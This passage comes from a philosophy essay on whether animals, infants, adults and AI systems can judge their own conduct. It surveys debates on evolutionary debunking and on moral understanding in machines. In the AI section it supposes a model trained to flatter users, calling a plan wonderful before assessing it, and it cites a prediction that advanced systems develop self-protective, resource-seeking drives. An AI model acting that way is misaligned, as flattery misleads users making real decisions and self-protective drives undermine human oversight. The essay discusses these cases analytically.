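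The complaint that sentimentalists confuse correcting a moral attitude with having one applies to Kantians too. Even if self-government is the source of moral obligation, people might hold that murder is wrong without being able to reflect in the way that would justify it, just as children can add correctly without knowing anything about the foundations of arithmetic. This is a good reason not to assume that the man on the bank reasons in the way a theory of justification describes. But a child who adds is still doing arithmetic, so the criticism lowers the standard for making a moral judgement without showing that a creature can meet it merely by being moved.

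Fitzpatrick thinks much of the dispute about animal morality is about words. The participants largely agree on what animals do, and even on which abilities they have, but disagree about which abilities count as "moral". He would rather ask about particular psychological mechanisms. Whether any animal can condemn its own past conduct is one such question, and the answer doesn't depend on how broadly we define "moral".

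### Why de Waal stops short

Few scientists have done more than Frans de Waal to find the beginnings of morality in apes, so his reasons for not calling them moral beings carry some weight. In *Natural normativity* (2014), he rejected the idea that chimpanzees are wantons, creatures that act on whatever impulse they have. Chimpanzees can delay taking a reward for up to 18 minutes if a better one is coming, and they play with toys more while they wait, apparently to distract themselves.

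De Waal also thought that animals behave normatively, by which he meant that they keep to a standard and correct departures from it. A spider repairs her damaged web. After a fight, two male chimpanzees may sit apart in a tree for ten minutes until one holds out a hand, and then they kiss and groom each other. High-ranking males break up other chimpanzees' fights without regard to their usual friendships.

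But he found much less evidence that apes care how others behave in situations that don't involve the apes themselves. Following the anthropologist Edward Westermarck, he held that moral emotions are disinterested, because they concern how anyone in a given position ought to be treated. He thought animals may judge whether behaviour achieves their goals without judging whether it is right or wrong. He also said we don't know whether they ever feel obliged to be good, or guilty when they fail.

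De Waal's kind of normativity involves little. A spider shows it when she treats a hole in her web as something to repair, whether the wind or her own clumsiness made it. His most suggestive example is a bonobo that bit another, soon came back, remembered exactly where the bite was, and spent half an hour licking it. This looks much like remorse, and de Waal acknowledged that it suggests some evaluation of a past act.

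The bonobo's behaviour would be easier to interpret if we knew whether it would have licked the wound just as long had a third animal given the bite. If so, it was probably caring for a companion. If it tended only wounds it had inflicted, its own part in the injury mattered to it in some way, but it might still have been repairing a useful friendship, as primates often do after fights. De Waal called the idea that animals have internalised standards highly speculative, and this single case is too little evidence to change that.

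### Duane's rage

A chimpanzee named Duane killed a female, Lola, by beating her and throwing her from a tree when she would not follow him. He had apparently misunderstood her. She was offering to mate with him where they were, while he wanted to lead her away from the group first. The writer Carl Safina saw the killing as frustrated rage, since a male chimpanzee gains nothing by killing a fertile female.

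Philosophers disagree about whether Duane acted wrongly. On the traditional view he did not, because he couldn't understand that he should have stopped. The opposing argument is that we would blame a man who killed a woman in the same kind of rage, and would hardly excuse him because his emotions overcame him. Rowlands's distinction allows a middle position, that Duane had bad motives but does not deserve blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others would go further and hold him responsible. They think we resent people for the ill will or indifference in their conduct, whether or not they thought about morality, and Duane was plainly indifferent to what happened to Lola.

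Someone could accept the harshest of these views and still doubt that Duane could judge himself. We sometimes blame people who see nothing wrong with what they did, and we may blame them partly for failing to see that it was wrong.

If Lola's screams had distressed Duane so much that he let her go, Rowlands could say, perhaps rightly, that a moral reason had moved him. But his distress would only have been a stronger feeling opposing his rage, as pity opposed the boy's urge to smash the toad in William James's story. Duane could have let her go without thinking that his rage, or the blows he had already struck, were wrong.

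If he had later gone back and sat beside her body, we would be unsure why, as we are with the bonobo. He might have missed her, or been puzzled that she didn't move. To judge as the man on the bank did, he would have had to remember the beating as his own act and think he ought not to have done it. Rats and chimpanzees may be moved, without reflection, by another animal's suffering, but none of these experiments or observations shows an animal making that judgement.

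## Whether the standard itself comes from instinct

Unlike the rats and chimpanzees, the man on the bank remembers what he did and thinks he ought not to have done it. But he has to judge the act by some standard, perhaps that nobody should abandon a companion in danger, and he may have inherited that standard as he inherited his fear. If so, the verdicts of Lewis's "third thing", which judges between instincts, would themselves come from instinct.

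Whether people inherited the *ability* to make moral judgements is a separate question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if this ability is only a by-product of general intelligence, evolved emotions may have shaped what people condemn since they first made such judgements.

### Helpers and hinderers

Researchers can test whether a standard is untaught by looking for it in people too young to have learned it. In *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers*, the psychologist Kiley Hamlin (2013) argued that humans have an innate moral core, which stays largely intact throughout life and limits what later experience can change. By innate, she meant that some aspects of morality emerge without particular experiences, such as being helped or harmed, seeing others helped or harmed, or hearing from adults which acts are wrong.

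Her best-known evidence comes from an experiment with Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. They showed infants of 6 and 10 months a wooden character with googly eyes that tried and failed to climb a hill. Sometimes a Helper bumped it up, and sometimes a Hinderer bumped it down. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), they reported that infants preferred the Helper to the Hinderer, the Helper to a neutral character, and the neutral character to the Hinderer.

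Later experiments tried to exclude simpler explanations. Infants preferred a puppet that returned a ball to another puppet over one that stole it, but had no such preference when the puppets did the same things to a mechanical claw. In another experiment, a puppet repeatedly grasped one of two toys and then lost access to both. Two onlookers each lifted a door, one giving the puppet the toy it had chosen and the other giving it the toy it had avoided. Ten-month-olds strongly preferred the onlooker who had given the puppet its chosen toy, unless the onlookers had been away while the puppet was choosing. So the infants seemed to take account of what the onlookers knew. In 2013 Hamlin wrote that between 75% and 100% of infants old enough to reach had preferred the Helper in every one of her group's studies.

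Other laboratories have had trouble repeating the original result. For *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone took detailed advice from Hamlin on how to run the experiment, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the Helper. The ManyBabies consortium, which coordinates infant research across many laboratories, then ran a much larger study and reported in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) that 49.34% of infants chose the Helper. In a version where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance, and the two did not differ significantly from each other.

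Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents took part in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants but could include only 567, aged between 5.5 and 10.5 months. Losing so many is a weakness. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of ten years of ManyBabies research, also warns that larger samples alone cannot overcome the limitations of current methods. Still, if three-quarters of infants preferred the Helper, a study of this size should have found some sign of it.

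Hamlin has continued to find a preference for helpers with other methods. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers But Do Not Reliably Evaluate Inconsistent Actors*, showed infants videos of puppets returning or taking a ball, and the infants looked more at the consistent helpers. But when a puppet acted out of character one time in five, the infants' responses were mixed if the odd act came last and showed no preference if it came first. The paper also cites a meta-analysis that finds an overall preference for helpers despite the failed replications. Infants may well have some preference for helpers, but the hill experiment is no longer good evidence for it.

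Such a preference would fall short of a moral judgement in any case. Goldman's *origins of morality puppet show style* quotes the 2007 researchers' argument that the infants' evaluations shared one crucial component with genuine moral judgements, because the infants were unaffected third parties. This resembles the disinterestedness that de Waal found little of in apes. But a hiker who meets two dogs will prefer the one she has just seen being gentle with a stranger, without necessarily thinking that the other has done anything wrong. The infants were also evaluating somebody else, and none of these experiments tested whether an infant disapproves of its own acts.

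### Intuition first, reasons afterwards

The reasons adults give for their judgements may come too late to explain them. In 2001 the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt proposed that someone who hears of an act usually first has an intuition, a quick feeling that the act is good or bad, which produces the judgement. The person looks for reasons afterwards, often because someone else asks, and looks for ones that support the judgement. In one of Haidt's examples, a woman's gut feeling against abortion leads her to believe that life begins at conception, but she thinks she opposes abortion because of that belief.

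Haidt thought that people rarely reason their way to a judgement, though he mentioned philosophers as likely exceptions. He gave a larger role to other people's arguments, which can change our minds by arousing new intuitions. On his model, the man on the bank probably felt a pang when he remembered the woman, and only then told himself that she had been within reach.

The best-known evidence for this model comes from interviews that Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy held with 30 American students in 2000. They told the students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who decide to sleep together once while travelling. The two use contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most students said this was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these out. Many eventually admitted they could not explain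 their judgement, but they stuck to it. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding.

Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman re-examined the story in 2015. They found that many participants did not believe the siblings would escape harm, despite what the story said. Others thought incest was wrong in itself, which is a reason that doesn't depend on consequences. When the researchers excluded everyone who had either kind of reason, hardly anyone still counted as dumbfounded. Counting these as reasons seems fair to the participants, since we still have a reason to condemn a drunk driver even if an interviewer insists that he got home without hitting anyone.

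But the reanalysis may overstate how many people had reasons for their judgment. In 2017 Cillian McHugh and colleagues again produced dumbfounding in interviews and computer tasks, and they later found it in Chinese and Indian samples too. In 2020 they reported that many participants who endorsed a principle about harm when it was shown on screen had not mentioned it themselves, or did not apply it consistently to other cases. Agreeing with a reason a researcher supplies is weak evidence of having judged for that reason. So some people probably do condemn the siblings without any reason they could state, though fewer than the first interviews suggested.

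Haidt also cited a study in which people condemned using the national flag to clean a toilet. Their feelings predicted their judgements better than their beliefs about harm did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who think the act disrespectful have a reason to condemn it even if it harms nobody. They may have trouble explaining this reason only because there is little more to say about why disrespect is bad.

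The flag example also shows that an intuition need not be an instinct, since nobody is born with an attitude to flags. After years of study, a chess master may see the best move immediately but need several minutes to explain it. A moral intuition may similarly depend on earlier reflection, either by the person himself or by people who taught him. If Haidt is right, the man's judgement came quickly, but he could have learned the standard behind it.

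### Automatic settings and manual mode

The philosopher and psychologist Joshua Greene agrees with Haidt that most everyday moral thinking is intuitive, but he has more confidence in reasoning. Greene (2010), in *A New Science of Morality, Part 2*, compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic portrait setting takes decent pictures quickly. A photographer who wants something the manufacturer did not anticipate has to adjust the camera herself, which is slower and makes mistakes more likely.

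Greene thinks automatic reactions work well in situations that natural selection, culture or personal experience has prepared people for, but badly with new problems. He takes an example from the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people would think a man monstrous if he let a child drown in a shallow pond to save his expensive suit, but not if he bought the suit instead of giving the money to save a child abroad. Greene suspects that we under-react to the distant child because our emotions evolved to respond to people in front of us.

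His main evidence comes from imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, you can stop it only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. About 90% of people accept diverting the trolley. In one of Greene's versions of the footbridge case, about 30% accepted pushing the man, but about 60% of another group accepted dropping him through a trapdoor.

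According to Greene, the thought of pushing someone sets off an emotional alarm, which competes with the calculation that five lives are worth more than one. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in emotion, are four to five times more likely than other people to approve of pushing. Greene also argues that the use of physical force cannot matter morally in itself. If a friend phoned from the bridge to ask what he should do, nobody would tell him it depended on whether he would use his hands or a switch. So we can use reasoning to identify what sets off an intuition and to find grounds for discounting it.

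Physical force accounts for only part of the difference, though. Approval rises by about 30 percentage points when a trapdoor replaces the push, and by another 30 when the switch replaces the trapdoor, even though neither the trapdoor nor the switch requires touching anyone. Greene acknowledges that other factors matter. Many philosophers would say that one of them is a good reason to judge the cases differently, because the trapdoor uses a man's death to save the others, whereas the switch redirects an existing threat. They can also accept Greene's evidence about emotion, since people would presumably react strongly to pushing the man if it were seriously wrong.

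Manual mode also has to start from somewhere. We can establish by arithmetic that five is more than one, but not that death is bad or that everyone's death counts equally. We seem to rely on intuition for both, and natural selection may have influenced those intuitions too. Greene grants that moral reasoning has roots in intuition but thinks it owes much more to abstraction and argument. Even if he is right, careful reasoning from a mistaken premise preserves the mistake.

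### Street's dilemma

In 2006 the American philosopher Sharon Street extended this worry to all our evaluative attitudes, including those we rely on when we reflect. Her target was moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on the content of our evaluative attitudes.
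2. Either this influence had no relation to independent moral truths, or natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped those truths.
3. If there was no relation, our attitudes could match the truths only by a remarkable coincidence, and we have no reason to think that one occurred.
4. If natural selection favoured ancestors who grasped the truths, realists are offering a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one explains more. Certain attitudes made our ancestors behave in ways that left more descendants, whether or not the attitudes were correct.
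5. So realists must either accept that we have no moral knowledge or defend a poor scientific hypothesis.

Street thinks we should give up realism instead.

A comparison with eyesight makes the fourth premise plausible. An ancestor who mistook a cliff edge for level ground would have fallen off, so natural selection favoured fairly accurate vision. But an ancestor who felt that he ought to feed his children would have raised more of them even if there were no truth about what he ought to do. Darwin's bees would have felt just as sure that they ought to kill their brothers.

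Street allows that the man on the bank may be right to condemn his flight. If moral truth depends on people's attitudes, his condemnation can be true because it follows from what he himself values. She denies only that he has discovered something that would be true whatever anyone valued.

The philosopher David Copp argues that natural selection could have led people towards moral truth. He thinks moral truths concern the codes that enable societies to meet needs such as stability and cooperation. Emotions that evolved in social groups would tend to favour such codes, so people's moral beliefs would be roughly right. Street replied that Copp finds this theory plausible because he has the same evolved emotions. If so, the theory can't serve as an independent test of our moral beliefs, because the same emotions shaped both.

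### Reasoning beyond its origins

Other realists reject Street's first premise. They point out that people have used abilities that evolved for practical purposes to learn things that would not have helped their ancestors survive or reproduce. Mathematicians have proved, for instance, that there is a prime number between any whole number greater than 1 and its double.

William FitzPatrick, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on morality and evolution (not the Fitzpatrick who writes about animal morality), argues that we explain a belief of this kind by citing the proof that convinced the believer, not her evolutionary history. He thinks people can also reason autonomously about morality, following standards appropriate to the subject and not merely serving their evolved instincts. Like Sidgwick, he notes that if we distrusted all human reasoning, we would have to distrust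 the theory of evolution too.

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer described how moral reasoning might outgrow its origins. He compared reason to an escalator that may carry people further than they meant to go. A man who has to justify his conduct to his tribe must offer reasons that others could accept, not just say that it suits him. Once he is used to doing that, he may notice that his tribe is only one among many and that the same reasons apply to outsiders.

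FitzPatrick mentions people who believe that they should impoverish themselves to help distant strangers, or that human beings should stop having children. He finds it hard to see how evolution could have distorted anyone's reasoning toward these views. Concern for strangers may be easier to explain than he suggests. His own entry describes how a general sympathy could have evolved when people had little contact with outsiders and might now misfire, much as a taste for fat does in a world of fast food. The belief that people should stop having children is harder to explain this way.

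Street answers that we can assess some of our evaluative attitudes only by using others. If evolution has contaminated all of them, the attitudes we rely on when we reflect are as contaminated as the ones we are testing. FitzPatrick objects that she is assuming what she needs to prove. The attitudes we rely on are thoroughly contaminated only if evolutionary influence pervades our moral thinking, and someone who believes that people have reasoned their way to some moral truths will not accept that it does.

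This is a good reply to an argument that claims to refute realism, but it leaves moral reasoning less secure than mathematics. A hostile colleague can check every step of a mathematician's proof, whereas people often need moral intuitions to decide which premises to accept. FitzPatrick gives good reasons to think that autonomous moral reasoning is possible, but it is still hard to tell when someone has achieved it.

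### Condemning favouritism

The man's judgement on the bank is a poor test of these views, because he would probably condemn his flight whether he judged from an evolved attachment to his companions or from careful reasoning. A judgement that opposes an evolved tendency is a better test. For example, an official handing out blankets after the flood doesn't have enough, and she gives them first to families from her own village, although families from across the river are colder. This feels natural to her at the time, but a week later she judges that it was wrong.

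Research on infants suggests where her favouritism may come from. Hamlin reports that infants prefer puppets that hinder a character unlike themselves to puppets that help it, and that toddlers expect people to divide things equally as long as everyone has contributed equally or belongs to the same group. The trouble with the hill experiment is a reason for caution about these findings. But if they are right, the official's untaught sense of fairness may not cover the families across the river, and someone who thinks her standard is innate would have to explain how it came to include them.

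Haidt could say that she remembered a shivering child from the other village, felt a pang, and then found a principle to justify it. He would also have to explain why the pang overcame her loyalty, and he might reasonably say that her culture had taught her to disapprove of favouritism. But somebody must have been the first to disapprove of it, as with slavery. On Greene's view, she used deliberate reasoning, which he calls manual mode, to correct an automatic loyalty that suited life in small groups. He would have to add that she began with an intuition, perhaps that being cold is bad for anyone.

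FitzPatrick himself uses the example of favouritism, arguing that someone who learns that evolution has disposed her to favour her own group can use this knowledge to decide that the favouritism is unwarranted. But she can't infer that from its origin alone, because evolution has also disposed her to feed her children, which is warranted. She needs a further reason, and the obvious one is that a family's need for a blanket does not depend on which side of the river the family comes from.

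Consistency alone would not lead her to this conclusion. She could hold without contradiction that every official should favour their own village, including an official from across the river. To condemn what she did, she has to think that a family's village is irrelevant to whether it should get a blanket. FitzPatrick must say that she can recognise this as a truth. Street must say that the official has found her concern for need to be more fundamental to her than her loyalty, and that both concerns have an evolutionary history. Street also has to accept that an official who cared about nothing more fundamental than her village might make no mistake in keeping every blanket for it. Most of us will find this hard to believe, though Street can reply that our objection relies on our own evaluative attitudes.

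According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think evolution disposed us to favour our own group when we perceive a threat from outsiders, such as disease or competition, and to be more inclusive when we do not. They also think people can extend their concern by reasoning. On this view, the official may have favoured her village because the flood frightened her, and regretted it only because she felt safe again. If a rumour of disease across the river made her stop thinking she had done wrong, her judgement probably depended on feeling safe. If the rumour made her afraid of the other villagers but she still thought they should have had the blankets, that would suggest she had reached her judgement by reasoning.

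## Moral understanding and the arguments about artificial systems

The official can say that favouring her own village was wrong because the families across the river were colder. If a trusted colleague had told her it was wrong and she had just believed him, she would still have judged her act correctly, but she would not have grasped why it was wrong. Philosophers call this grasp of why an act is wrong "moral understanding". Much of the dispute about whether an artificial system could judge its own conduct concerns whether it could have this understanding or only repeat what people have said.

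### Knowing that an act is wrong and grasping why

Alison Hills, an Oxford philosopher, described moral understanding as a set of abilities in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, quotes her list of six. Let p be the claim that an act is wrong, and q the reason why it is wrong. Someone who understands why p can:

1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
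2. explain it in her own words;
3. work out from q that p is true, or probably true;
4. work out a similar conclusion, p′, from a similar reason, q′;
5. supply q when she hears only that p;
6. supply q′ when she hears only that p′.

For the man at the river, p is that he should not have left the woman, and q is that she was likely to drown and he could have saved her by holding out a hand. To show the fourth ability, he might work out that a hiker should not leave an injured companion on a mountain at nightfall, which does not follow from a rule against leaving people in rivers.

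Paulina Sliwa discusses the case of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she takes someone else's word that eating meat is wrong. If her adviser is reliable, she may well know that it is wrong. But when a host offers her oysters, she has to ask again. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) considers several explanations of why such reliance seems odd, including that we should try to gain and use moral understanding. Altepeter's *Becoming One’s Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's contrast between a virtuous person, who is "her own moral compass", and someone who merely has access to one.

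Sliwa thinks Hills separates understanding from knowledge too sharply. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list of abilities leaves out the importance of first-personal experience. For example, a man whose schoolmates mocked his stammer may see at once that a joke at work is cruel, even if he can't yet explain why. Hills could reply that the man's experience led him to understand cruelty but isn't part of that understanding. The disagreement matters for machines because a system could display all six of Hills's abilities in writing, but it is unclear what would count as its first-personal experience.

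Understanding why an act is wrong may also not be enough to guide what a person does. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024) distinguishes understanding why an act is wrong from understanding how its wrongness bears on what one should do. A student might explain very well why plagiarism is wrong and still copy an essay from a friend. He has the abilities Hills describes, but he does not give the wrongness of plagiarism the authority that Butler thought conscience should have.

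### What would count as instinct in a machine

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time. According to *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026), developers train it on a large body of human writing to predict the next piece from those before it. The model then computes a probability for every possible next piece and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Developers normally train it further to produce more of the answers that people rate highly.

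Suppose this training has left a model with a tendency to praise whatever users show it. A man describes his plan to open a restaurant but has forgotten to budget for rent. The model calls the plan wonderful before assessing it. When he asks whether it was right to encourage him, the model generates a paragraph saying that it was wrong because he could have lost his savings.

The tendency to praise is a trained disposition that resembles an instinct. It operates without the model having to grasp its purpose, and it can conflict with other dispositions, such as a tendency to warn people about money. Training also resembles natural selection in that both keep what produces certain results without conveying why those results are favored.

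But an instinct develops without teaching, and training is at least similar to teaching. In that respect, the model's praise is more like a soldier's salute than a goose's retrieval of her egg. The model also has no evolutionary history or bodily needs. The man at the river ran because he, like his ancestors, has a body that can drown, whereas the model gains nothing by flattering anyone.

Training produced both the model's flattery and the standard by which it criticises that flattery. If Street is right, evolution likewise shaped both people's impulses and the standards they judge them by, so a shared origin can't fully explain why the model's standard may seem less independent than a person's. It matters more that developers can adjust the disposition and the standard together. They could train a model to flatter people and to approve of flattery, and its verdicts would then always agree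 with its conduct. By contrast, the people who taught the man at the river that he should not desert a companion did not design his fear.

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, objects to this kind of comparison. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had predicted that advanced systems would develop "basic drives", for example to protect themselves and acquire resources. Véliz replies that this is only a manner of speaking, because humans feel the pull of their drives and algorithms do not. She may be right about algorithms, but an instinct need not involve a felt pull. Nobody knows whether an *Ammophila* wasp feels anything when it stocks its nests, and its behaviour is instinctive either way.

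### Feeling and the meaning of harm

Véliz's main argument concerns moral understanding. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human being and behaves like one but has no experiences. A *moral* zombie would give to charity and betray its friends without ever feeling pity or guilt. Véliz thinks that algorithms are a limited version of such a creature, and she argues roughly as follows:

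1. To act for moral reasons, one must understand what it means to hurt someone.
2. Nobody can understand this without having felt pain or pleasure.
3. Algorithms feel nothing.
4. So algorithms cannot act for moral reasons.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason if it has never felt pain. She doesn't think it must have felt the same pain, since people who have never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But she holds that values could only be "items on a list" for an AI that has felt nothing. A programmer might tell it not to make people cry, then add an exception for vaccinating children, then another, but it would still be following substitutes for morality.

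Semler rejects the second premise. She points out that besides the concept of pain we get from feeling it, we have a third-person concept, which we use whenever we think about other people's pain. A machine with only the third-person concept could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. She thinks that this is enough to know one's obligations, and that none of Hills's six abilities requires consciousness.

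A few people are born unable to feel physical pain. They can learn that it is wrong to burn someone, and can presumably explain why, which supports Semler. But they have felt fear, disappointment and grief, so they know what it is like when things go badly for them. Véliz can reply that they extend this knowledge to pain, as people who have never given birth extend theirs to childbirth. She can also question whether a machine that had never felt anything could know that pain is bad, which is one item in Semler's list. It might know that people *call* pain bad, but it is hard to say what more it would know if it knew that pain *is* bad.

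Semler could answer by pointing to what the machine can do. If it judged unfamiliar cases as well as a thoughtful person and explained its judgements as clearly, Véliz would have to say that it still lacked understanding, as she is willing to say of moral zombies, which by definition do everything we do. The two philosophers would then disagree only about whether these abilities amount to understanding.

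The third premise is less certain than it sounds. Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, just as she can't prove it of rocks, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms do feel.

Mark Coeckelbergh argued in *Moral appearances* (2010) that if morality depends on emotions, robots without emotions could at most follow rules, and that such "psychopathic" robots would be dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because human psychopaths can often tell which acts other people condemn, as the sorting experiments suggested, and they are dangerous partly because they want things and don't much care whom they hurt to get them. A robot with no emotions would not be greedy or vengeful, though like other machines it could still be dangerous if people were careless in instructing it.

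Coeckelbergh was not entirely pessimistic, because he thought that robots might learn to appear to have emotions, and that human morality also relies on appearances. This is a sensible point about how people get along, since we usually have only our neighbours' faces and words to go by, and we trust them. But the man on the bank was alone when he condemned himself, so his judgement can't have consisted in how he appeared to anyone.

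### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that armies should not use weapons that select their own targets. They offered two arguments, both of which they meant to apply to every future machine. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) sets out the first:

1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
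2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgement.

The second premise draws on philosophers such as John McDowell, who thought that however subtle a code we drew up, applying it mechanically would in some cases strike us as wrong. The proxies in Véliz's vaccination example fail in this way.

The first premise is the weak one. As Philosophical Disquisitions points out, programmers need not write down any moral principles if a machine can infer its own from a large number of examples. A trained model does follow step-by-step instructions, but these are for multiplying and adding numbers. Equations for every cell in McDowell's brain would not be a moral code, even if they predicted all his judgements. So a machine may be able to make moral judgements even if morality is uncodifiable in McDowell's sense.

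The second argument would apply even to a machine that judged as well as people do. It runs roughly:

1. To act for a reason, one must have certain attitudes, such as a desire together with a belief, or a belief that something counts in favour of the act.
2. Machines have no such attitudes.
3. So machines cannot act for any reason, and therefore cannot act for the right one.

Purves and his colleagues compared sending such a machine to war with sending a sociopath who obeys the rules but is unmoved by moral reasons. Most people would object to the sociopath even if he never shot a civilian.

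Some of the replies concern only whether to use autonomous weapons. Philosophical Disquisitions compares a hypothetical soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks a wrong target 20% of the time, with a machine that lacks such judgement but picks a wrong target 5% of the time. Many people would prefer the machine. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) adds that a machine that can't act for the wrong reason may be preferable to ordinary soldiers, who sometimes do. Both are serious points about war, but neither shows that the machine understands anything.

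Semler's reply bears on moral understanding because she denies that acting for moral reasons requires consciousness. She says responding to such reasons takes three abilities. An agent must be able to notice morally relevant facts, such as that the quick way home would injure a bystander, treat them as counting for or against what it might do, and adjust its decision to them, so that it would have decided differently if the facts had been different. She argues that the usual theories of belief and desire define these states by what they represent or what they do, not by how they feel.

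This account has the advantage of being testable. Suppose a program sends the only free ambulance to a man with chest pains rather than a boy with a sprained wrist. It should send the ambulance to the boy if we change the report to say he has stopped breathing, but not if we change only his surname. Passing one such test can't be enough, though, because a smoke alarm also responds to the right fact and ignores irrelevant ones. The program would have to weigh severity against other considerations, including ones its makers had not anticipated. The abilities Semler describes would then begin to look like those Hills describes.

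Purves and his colleagues could insist that even this program has no beliefs or desires, but they would then have to explain what is missing. If their answer is consciousness, their argument depends on the same premise as Véliz's.

### A law that the machine gives itself

Critics who follow Kant in thinking that moral agents govern themselves can argue:

1. A moral agent acts on a law that it gives itself.
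2. An artificial system acts on aims and standards that its makers gave it.
3. So an artificial system is not a moral agent.

Stated like this, the argument also excludes people. Nobody chooses their instincts, first language or parents, and the man at the river acquired both his fear and his disapproval of it before he could consent to either. If he can govern himself by standards he was given, then a machine can't be prevented from doing the same merely because its standards come from its makers.

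A better version of the second premise is that a machine can't *assess* the aims it was given. Véliz, who describes her own position as closer to Hume's, argues this too. For-profit colleges in the United States have used algorithms to find customers in the poorest postcodes. Such an algorithm can't ask whether it should prey on vulnerable people, and it can't quit. A killer robot can't become a pacifist by considering what it has done. She adds that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only programme it one way or another.

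That was a fair description of the software she had in mind, but it doesn't fit language models so easily. If someone types an objection to a model's advice, the next answer may change although nobody has reprogrammed the model. This looks like persuasion, but a bad objection or mere repetition can sometimes produce the same change, so the change alone doesn't show that the model responded to a reason. People also give way to bad arguments and nagging. To tell whether a person or a model is responding to reasons, we have to find out whether good reasons work better than bad ones.

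Developers could also undo the change by retraining the model, but being alterable doesn't rule out self-government. A person may govern himself even if someone could later brainwash him.

In *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. He argues that it has such a commitment if it has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards a goal, a condition researchers could look for. This capacity is roughly the ability to keep pursuing the goal as well as the system's resources allow by making suitable changes in itself. For example, a system committed to honesty might detect that it exaggerates when it answers in a hurry, and take longer.

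This takes more than obedience, and Frankfurt's wanton can't do it. Korsgaard would probably still find something missing, because a skilled forger might improve himself in the same way to make better forgeries. He could examine everything about his methods without asking whether he ought to forge. Fleig-Goldstein can reply that the forger is committed to the wrong norm, but a Kantian wants an agent who could discover that for himself.

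### Sampling and choosing

Keshet's 2026 argument is about language models in particular, and it is among the most direct recent arguments against treating them as moral agents. In short:

1. Only an agent whose actions express commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To have commitments, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
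3. Language models have neither capacity.
4. So language models cannot be morally responsible.

A man who deceives a friend can later defend or repudiate what he did, whereas a man who injures somebody during an epileptic seizure has nothing to defend. Keshet illustrates the second premise with a thermometer. If it displays 22°C in a colder room, it is malfunctioning, not mistaken, because the number means something only to the people who read it. He thinks a model's sentences, too, are about things only to the people who read them. A model learns how words relate to other words, and even models that also process pictures often rely too much on text.

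Keshet supports the third premise partly by describing how models work. The program draws each piece of text at random from a range of probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. He is right that this variety isn't choice, though someone might mistake it for choice. If the man at the river had tossed a coin to decide whether to stay, he would not have been freer than a man who stayed for the woman's sake.

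But the randomness doesn't count against the model either. Developers can switch it off so that the program always takes the most probable piece, and the computation behind the probabilities stays the same. Keshet calls that computation statistical and infers that it can't involve evaluating reasons. A neurologist could likewise describe a judge's deliberation as cells firing at certain rates, without mentioning reasons. Keshet allows that genuine meaning may have a physical basis, so he needs to explain why cells can provide one and a trained network can't. His remarks about words and pictures are a start, but they describe limitations that could shrink as developers connect models to cameras and machinery.

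His most telling example concerns commitment. A model may answer in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking one, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar difficulty, that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives rather than a single stable one. People contradict themselves too, but when they notice, they usually feel some pressure to give up one of the claims. Whether anything comparable happens in a model is partly an empirical question. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that some models justified fairly primitive choices with sophisticated moral reasoning.

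*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* also discusses what researchers call the facsimile problem. When a model answers a moral question well, it is hard to tell whether it has reasoned about the question or reproduced a pattern from its training data. Some of the abilities on Hills's list are better tests of this than others. A model could show the first two by paraphrasing an explanation it was trained on, and if the case is familiar, it could show the third and fifth as well. The fourth and sixth would be harder to fake if the case is new to the model, but that is difficult to guarantee for a system trained on much of what people have written.

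Semler argues that a machine without consciousness could be a moral agent, but she does not claim that any existing system has passed such a test. Her view is therefore compatible with Keshet's argument that systems built like today's language models are not moral agents.

### What the earlier accounts would require

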